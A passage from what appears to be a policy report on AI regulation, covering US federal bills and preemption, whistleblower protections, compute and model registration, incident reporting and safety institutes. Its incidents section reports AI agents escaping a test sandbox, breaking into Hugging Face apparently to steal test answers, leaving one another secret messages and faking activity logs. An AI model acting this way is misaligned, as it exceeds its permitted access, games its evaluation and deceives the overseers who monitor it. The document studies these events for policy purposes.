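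In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Hashim has strong views on what the law should contain, but he was comparing the draft with an existing bipartisan bill.

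### Stronger bills after the election

On 19 November, about two weeks after the elections, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer preempts stronger state laws. The bill also lost its Republican lead sponsor, Obernolte, at least for the time being. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he was still in talks with Trahan in early December but had not formally joined the revised bill.

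Also on 19 November, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" as reasons for urgency. This is some evidence that scientists' statements influenced a legislator, although Beyer mentioned the incidents first and named no particular statement.

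By 4 December the outline had become a discussion draft, which Hashim and colleagues considered the strongest of the current federal proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The safety institute could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. In September, 22 researchers had asked for supervisors inside the companies and a mechanism for slowing development, and the draft contains versions of both. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency powers would begin almost at once.

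Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from the same week, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verifiers instead of government testers. Neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI draft would preempt stronger state laws.

### The case for and against preemption

Supporters of preemption want to avoid differing state rules. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it nationwide, so the strictest large state can in practice set the rules for everyone. Obernolte argued that a single federal law would give companies "clear rules of the road", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's office defended the June draft by arguing that the federal government could run audits and transparency rules better than the states,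 and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them.

The argument about federal capacity is stronger than the one about a patchwork of state laws. Federal agencies have access to intelligence on foreign hackers and weapons that a state attorney general usually lacks. The patchwork is a smaller problem because the three state laws are already much alike, and a company with over $500 million in annual revenue can meet the strictest version of each duty, such as New York's reporting deadline or the Illinois audit, without great expense.

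Opponents fear that a federal law would limit the states even if Congress never improved it. In a statement on the June draft, quoted by Roll Call, ARI president Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. In a letter to the Senate, ARI, Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). They wanted government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

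The July version of the FRONTIER Act was in most respects stronger than the laws it would have displaced. Its preemption clause barred new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. In their place, the bill offered licensed verifiers, emergency orders and much larger fines. At first, the public would probably have gained more protection than it lost, but the clause would have prevented states from making further improvements like the audit that Illinois added to California's model within a year. A federal law that sets only a minimum would let states keep making such improvements, but it gives companies less reason to support it.

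### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. They will chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor, so Obernolte's party will no longer be able to insist on preemption in the House. Bills still pending when the new Congress convenes will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, which will require some Republican support.

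Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and neither party alone is close to those numbers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that when the White House announced its accord with AI companies in September, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them.

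Nevertheless, the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A bill requiring such audits would be closer to White House practice than it would have been a year earlier. Preemption remains the harder issue, because Trump has sought it since 2025 and the three leading bills leave stronger state laws in place. The sponsors may have to offer him some preemption to get his signature, but they would then risk losing the support of safety groups.

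Federal adoption is rated "reversed" for Biden's 2023 order and "pending" for the bills before Congress. Both partly match the scientists' recommendations. The order required reports but no outside auditors. H.R. 9925, as introduced, provided for outside verifiers and a power to halt development, but left the burden of proof in emergencies with the government.

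## Whistleblower protection

Bengio and his co-authors called for mandatory whistleblower protection but didn't specify who should qualify or what people should be able to report. Those details largely determine whether a law helps anyone at an AI company, because many of the dangers researchers fear don't involve breaking the law.

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, for example, bars employers from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. It doesn't protect an engineer who thinks a model could help terrorists but can't name a statute the company is breaking. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its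 First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body could not have been sure of keeping their job.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

On 17 May 2024, three days before the scientists' paper went online, the news site Vox described the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2024), it banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk.

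Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. "This is on me", he wrote, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. On 23 May the company promised former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on disparaging it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI changed its position within six days because of press coverage, without an order from a court or regulator.

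Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter on 4 June. Six signed anonymously. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
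2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who helped write the 2024 paper, endorsed the letter, so it is the best available guide to the protections they wanted for whistleblowers.

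The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a signatory, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Under this distinction, an employee could publish a memo showing that managers had ignored a failed safety test, but not the model's design. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it before going public.

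### California's SB 53

Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, such as a false statement about safety, because it covers violations of every law. If a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who report it.

The Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this phrase could be read broadly or narrowly. Theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so the definition might cover everyone who works on information security. On a narrower reading, it might cover only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

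A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law would not count a risk of 49 deaths as catastrophic, and that few people can estimate the toll of a new kind of accident so precisely. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The section does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

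Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights and may not use contracts to block protected reports. An agreement like OpenAI's could therefore no longer stop a safety researcher from writing to the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, though it could still deter the researcher from giving an interview.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and show reports and responses every quarter to officers and directors, except those a report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim. The law also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded concern could therefore lose both their anonymity and their job without a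 remedy under this section.

The rules of proof are more favorable to employees. If a company fires a covered employee a month after she contacts the Attorney General, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway, according to the text on FindLaw. She can ask for an injunction while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

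The official penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. A lawsuit may therefore be the greater deterrent, but commentators disagree about what an employee could win. The Institute for Law & AI expects a successful employee to receive damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that the section does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages and that courts will have to decide what relief is available.

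### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced this with a narrower definition, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. The governor's expert panel had recommended also protecting contractors and third parties. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, had supported the broader draft and regretted the change.

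Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about a safety practice that "may not violate the law". But American aviation, rail and car-safety laws already protect such reports, and they cover contractors too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. Companies had argued that wider protection would expose trade secrets and invite unfair claims, and he said the sponsors had looked for a balance. Wiener could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name those involved.

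The critics are right about who lost protection, but the San Francisco Public Press goes too far in describing most reports as protected only after harm has occurred. A covered employee may report a danger before it causes harm. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list determines which jobs make someone a covered employee, not what they may report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* is more favourable to the law, calling the new rights unprecedented and suggesting that a good lawyer might extend them to some contractors.

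### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York legislators removed the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act before the final version. The section had covered contractors and subcontractors as well as employees, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which legislators broadened in 2021, still protects employees and independent contractors in every industry. They may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if it breaks no law, and the danger need not threaten 50 people. They must normally try to alert their employer before going to a public body. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York as having no whistleblower provisions, which is accurate only for the RAISE Act.

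Illinois's SB 315 follows California's SB 53 and, like it, protects only covered employees. SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents as an advance in the Illinois law. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act is more useful to most workers, because since January 2025 it has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith. Connecticut has also copied the Californian clauses. Its ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and large developers must open anonymous channels by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

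### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act added its own rules to those fields from 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, board members, job applicants, subcontractors' staff, and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower must prove it had other reasons. People may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, a provision close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter.

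The AI Office opened a secure online channel for reports about the AI Act on 24 November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. For the first eight months, however, the EU Whistleblower Directive protected people who used the channel only if their report also concerned a field the directive already covered, such as product safety.

A report must still concern a breach of law, or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. This requirement matters less in Europe than in California because the AI Act obliges developers to mitigate systemic risk, so releasing a dangerous model may itself be a breach. A larger limitation is geographic: the directive operates through member states' employment and other laws, and would probably do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

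### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it sets no compute or revenue threshold. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to members of Congress, regulators, law enforcement or managers.

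Workers would file complaints with the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if they had no final decision after 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, along with compensation and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force workers into private arbitration first.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but consider its wording about an appropriate response a serious flaw. A whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. They also note that the bill omits violations of state law, so reporting a breach of SB 53 would not qualify on that ground alone. The bill would often not cover staff of independent evaluation organisations, because they work for neither the developer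 nor one of its contractors in the usual sense. It also does not mention equity, which OpenAI's agreement had threatened.

The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* recorded no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version in July while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft, also contained whistleblower protections.

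### Company policies and the first disputes

In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that includes an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises that non-disparagement clauses will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. That promise covers much of the first "Right to Warn" principle, but neither company has accepted the fourth. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

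Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who now leads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in June 2026. He alleges that a co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). SB 53 had not yet taken effect then, so Kim has to rely on older California law. This may be why his complaint argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, not just that it was dangerous.

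In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 was already in force, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover such concerns.

### A contractor's warning under each regime

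Suppose a developer hires a self-employed tester for three months. She finds that a new model will guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The company has followed its own safety framework, which sets no limit on this ability, and it releases the model. She sends her results to the authorities, and the company ends her contract. The outcome depends on where she works:

| Regime | Covers a contractor? | Covers a lawful danger? | Likely outcome |
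|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | Only for covered employees, above the catastrophic threshold | No protection |
| New York | Yes | Yes | Protection, if she first tried to alert the company or an exception applies |
| Illinois | Only if she does not count as genuinely independent | Yes, under the general act | Uncertain |
| European Union | Yes | No, but the release may breach the AI Act | Protection, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that it does |
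| Federal law in force | No general protection | No general protection | No protection |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably protection |

New York is therefore "binding and in force" with a full match, although its general law predates the scientists' request. California and Connecticut are "binding and in force" with a partial match, because their laws don't protect most contractors, or most employees who report lawful dangers. Illinois's general act has the same ratings, while the clauses in SB 315 are "pending" with a partial match. The European Union is "binding and in force" with a partial match, because it protects only reports about breaches of law. The federal bill is "pending" with a partial match, because it adds the burden of proving an inadequate response. The developers' own policies are "voluntary" with a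 partial match.

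## Registration of models, compute reporting and incident reporting

Under the heading "Government insight", Bengio, Song and colleagues listed whistleblower protection and three more routine sources of information: registration, monitoring of supercomputers and incident reporting. A regulator that relies on whistleblowers alone learns only what people dare to tell it. The other three measures support one another. A register depends on developers' honesty about what they have trained, but a regulator that knows where the largest computers are can notice a training run that is missing from it. Incident reports then show which models have caused trouble.

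### The American reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports on models and supercomputers, but not on data sets. A company that was training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its defences against intruders, who held the model's weights and the model's safety test results. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they never trained a model on it.

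The department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and then tried to make it permanent. On 11 September its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, including their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Companies would also have had to answer the agency's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

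A cluster at that threshold needed roughly 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that developers were buying at the time. If it ran at 40% of its theoretical speed, a reportable training run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. The agency would therefore have known of every American machine that could produce a reportable model within a month, and could have compared its list of machines with its list of models. If a cluster had been busy all winter and its owner had reported no model, officials would have had a reason to ask why.

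The comparison would have had gaps. A report on a cluster gives its location and speed but not its workload, whereas the scientists wanted regulators to monitor how supercomputers are used. A company could also have split a training run across several smaller clusters, though it would still have had to report the model.

President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty while the survey was still a proposal. Few models, if any, had crossed 10²⁶ operations by then, so there was little chance to learn whether the rule was useful.

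### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act now contains the nearest thing in Western law to a register of frontier models. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model's training compute passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Developers book computers and prepare training text months ahead, so they usually know before a run begins whether it will pass the threshold.

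Suppose a developer takes the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation and doubles its training text to 30 trillion tokens. The estimate becomes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The model's training compute would be about seven times the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 28% below the American threshold of 10²⁶. Training would pass the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a seventh of the way through, and would need about 42 trillion to reach the American one. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but California would not require a transparency report. Biden's executive order would not have covered the model either.

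The provider tells the Commission little more than that the model exists and why it meets the test. It also keeps more detailed technical documentation, which it gives to the AI Office on request. This covers the model's design and size, the origin and filtering of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training.

Providers must publish a summary of their training content, using the Commission's template. They must describe their main data collections and name the largest sources of text they took from the web, normally the top 10% of domains by volume. The summary could reveal that a developer had copied a newspaper's site, but not whether it had removed papers on making viruses more transmissible, which matters more for the risks in the 2024 paper.

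American states rely on developers to publish information. California's SB 53 requires transparency reports, and a separate law, AB 2013, has since 1 January 2026 required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Developers post both documents on their own websites and need not publish either until they release the model. New York's disclosure statement will identify the company but contain little about any particular model. China's internet regulator already keeps a register of generative AI services open to the public.

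### What compute thresholds miss

All these duties except the EU's basic documentation and California's data summary depend on training compute, which reflects how developers improve models less closely than it did in 2023. Most of the computing once went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained much from steps after pretraining, such as training models by trial and error on programming and mathematics, letting them reason at length before answering, and giving them tools such as a web browser.

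California's law counts later training as well as pretraining, and European guidance does much the same. But later training can add a lot of ability with a modest number of operations. If the developer in the example used another 10²⁵ operations to teach its model to find software flaws, the total would be 8.2 × 10²⁵, still under the American threshold, even if the model had become highly skilled at hacking. The computing used to run a model after training doesn't count, so the total is the same whether a developer runs one copy or 700 together.

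Pretraining has become more efficient too. Bengio, Song and colleagues put the gain from better training algorithms at 2.5 times a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need

10²⁶ ÷ 2.5³ = 6.4 × 10²⁴

in three years, which is below even the European threshold. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold would help only if it found out about this one.

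Developers have begun to raise the problem too. At a California legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, according to a CalMatters transcript, Anthropic's witness Kyla Guru asked whether legislators should lower the threshold, since less capable models were "also doing dangerous things". She said that one model in Anthropic's own security incidents was not a frontier model. She also described attackers who break an operation into small steps, use a weaker, freely downloadable model for the simpler ones, and return to a frontier model to finish. The weaker model could therefore contribute to a serious attack even if its developer had never been required to report anything.

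A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also more of the small, predictable ones that the scientists wanted to exempt. Compute is better used to decide which models officials should examine, roughly as the European Act does, than to measure how dangerous a model is.

### Clusters, cloud customers and chips

No American authority has collected regular reports on computing clusters since the repeal of Biden's order. EU energy-efficiency rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database. An official could use the database to find a large data centre, but not to tell whether it is training an AI model or streaming video.

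Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which could also act as a check. A cloud company knows who is paying for 50,000 chips and for how long, even if the customer has told the government nothing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished that rule either when Biden left office. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied checks to domestic customers as well. It would have required operators of large clusters to ask for the identity and business purpose of anyone buying enough computing power to train a model the bill covered, and to be able to cut that customer off. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

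Chip export controls have been the most active part of this field, though they aim mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Licensing also gives officials a record of who buys chips abroad. The Biden administration published a framework in January 2025 that extended licensing worldwide, but on 13 May, two days before its main requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department told enforcement officials not to apply them, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. The Trump administration drafted its own rule requiring American approval for exports to any country, then withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the draft as preliminary.

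An export licence records the first buyer, but chips can move afterwards. Senator Tom Cotton proposed in May 2025 that exporters equip advanced chips with location verification, and Nvidia later developed optional software that can do this. Such tracking would help investigators find smuggled chips. It would not cover clusters in Texas or Virginia, whose chips were never exported, or show what any cluster is computing.

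### What counts as an incident

The 2024 paper asked regulators to mandate incident reporting but did not define an incident. California, New York and Illinois share one definition, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, set out for the Institute for Law & AI. It has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
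- harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage);
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The AI Act's list is broader in most respects. A provider of a model with systemic risk must report a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Act requires only that reports come "without undue delay". The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each kind of event. New York's deadlines apply from 1 January 2027.

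| Event | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control and one person dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| A model permanently disables part of a power grid, causing $200 million in damage and no injuries | No report | No report | 2 days |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and no harm follows | 15 days, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | 72 hours, on the same condition | No specific duty |

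Illinois will treat the same events as incidents. No state has a shorter ordinary reporting deadline than New York. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to the National Law Review. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an authority that can respond.

Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, the state emergency agency in Illinois and the AI Office in the EU. California's portal also accepts confidential reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company that an AI system has attacked may therefore file a report, but it does not have to.

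California's definition does not distinguish between released and unreleased models. A report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. The AI Act is weaker on internal use because it generally excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or affect people's rights.

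### The incidents of 2026

The Californian definition had its first serious test in July. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the only service connecting the sandbox to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a *Politico* article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible.

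Nobody died and no one estimated the damage at close to $1 billion, so the breach could qualify only as deception. Arnold and Llerena, writing that month, thought this possible but doubtful. It was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing or had used every available means to finish the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to bring out hacking skills, not deceit. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute's exception is narrower than the one in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

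Later evidence strengthened the case for a report. Mission Local reported that the evaluation group METR found in late August that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the improvised message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is almost certainly deception. Whether it shows a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage is still a matter of judgement, which SB 53 leaves first to the developer.

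At the August hearing, the committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, whether any reports had arrived through the portal. Snow gave no number but said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". He did not specify which of the law's conditions it had failed. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* concluded that none of the three state laws would have required a report.

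After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations through a badly configured test environment. Meta disclosed an intrusion by its own systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these cases either. Snow acknowledged at the hearing that the state knew about the summer's intrusions only through voluntary disclosure.

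Anthropic found its three cases because it went back and looked for them. A deadline that starts at discovery puts no pressure on a developer to search its records, and may even give it a reason not to. A broader definition would not fix this weakness.

California has not published a count of the reports it has received, and its first annual summary is not due until January 2027. A total of zero in that summary could mean that no company had a qualifying incident, or that companies read the definition as narrowly as Cal OES did. The AI Act doesn't oblige the AI Office to publish the reports it receives about general-purpose models, so a European total may never appear.

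### Proposals for a wider duty

OpenAI noticed irregular behaviour by its agents in May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The company admitted in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses to catch this kind of warning, since the same fault may cause a crash next time.

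Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that reveal something unexpected about a model's dangerous abilities, or a failure of security, even if no harm results. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, because officials cannot learn from a short statement of the facts how secure a sandbox was or how long a breach went unnoticed. To limit the burden, they suggest that companies submit a brief notice at first and a full account after they have dealt with the emergency.

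The numbers so far give little support to the usual objection that a broad reporting duty would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced plans to strengthen the state's rules, cited "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited outside platforms. An emergency agency can read dozens of short reports a year. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because an early report may describe an unfixed software flaw.

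Newsom's plans, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2024 paper, was one of the four outside experts who advised on them. The plans are recommendations that the legislature would have to turn into law. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes that the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, because SB 1047 listed autonomous behaviour that no user had requested among its reportable incidents. But it too required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that the breach was covered.

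In Congress, the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, before the breach became public. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. It would also decide which models the duty covers, so it could include models below 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act also contains a reporting duty.

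### Scores

The incident-reporting request is so short that almost any compulsory scheme would satisfy its wording. But the scientists wanted reporting to help governments identify risks, and they criticised existing plans for leaving out systems still in development. Judged by that purpose, California's reporting requirement is a partial match, because it apparently missed every publicly known intrusion of 2026. The European requirement comes closer but is still a partial match, because its coverage of internal models is weak. The EU's energy database covers the same subject as the request on supercomputers but does not otherwise match it.

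| | Registration of models and data | Monitoring of supercomputers | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Binding and in force, partial | Not attempted | Binding and in force, partial |
| New York | Pending, partial | Not attempted | Pending, partial |
| Illinois | Pending, nominal | Not attempted | Pending, partial |
| European Union | Binding and in force, partial | Binding and in force, nominal | Binding and in force, partial |
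| United States, federal | Reversed, partial; new bill pending, partial | Reversed, partial | Pending, partial |

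## Government AI safety institutes

Registration, audits and incident reports are useful only if officials can understand what companies send them. Bengio and his co-authors therefore wanted national institutions with technical expertise, the authority to act swiftly, much more money and talent than governments planned to provide, and the means to support international agreements. In the West, the nearest equivalents are Britain's AI Security Institute, a small center in the US Commerce Department, and the European Commission's AI Office.

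The British, American and EU bodies all predate the *Science* paper, so the scientists were asking governments to strengthen bodies that already existed. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. The Biden administration announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024.

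### New names in London and Washington

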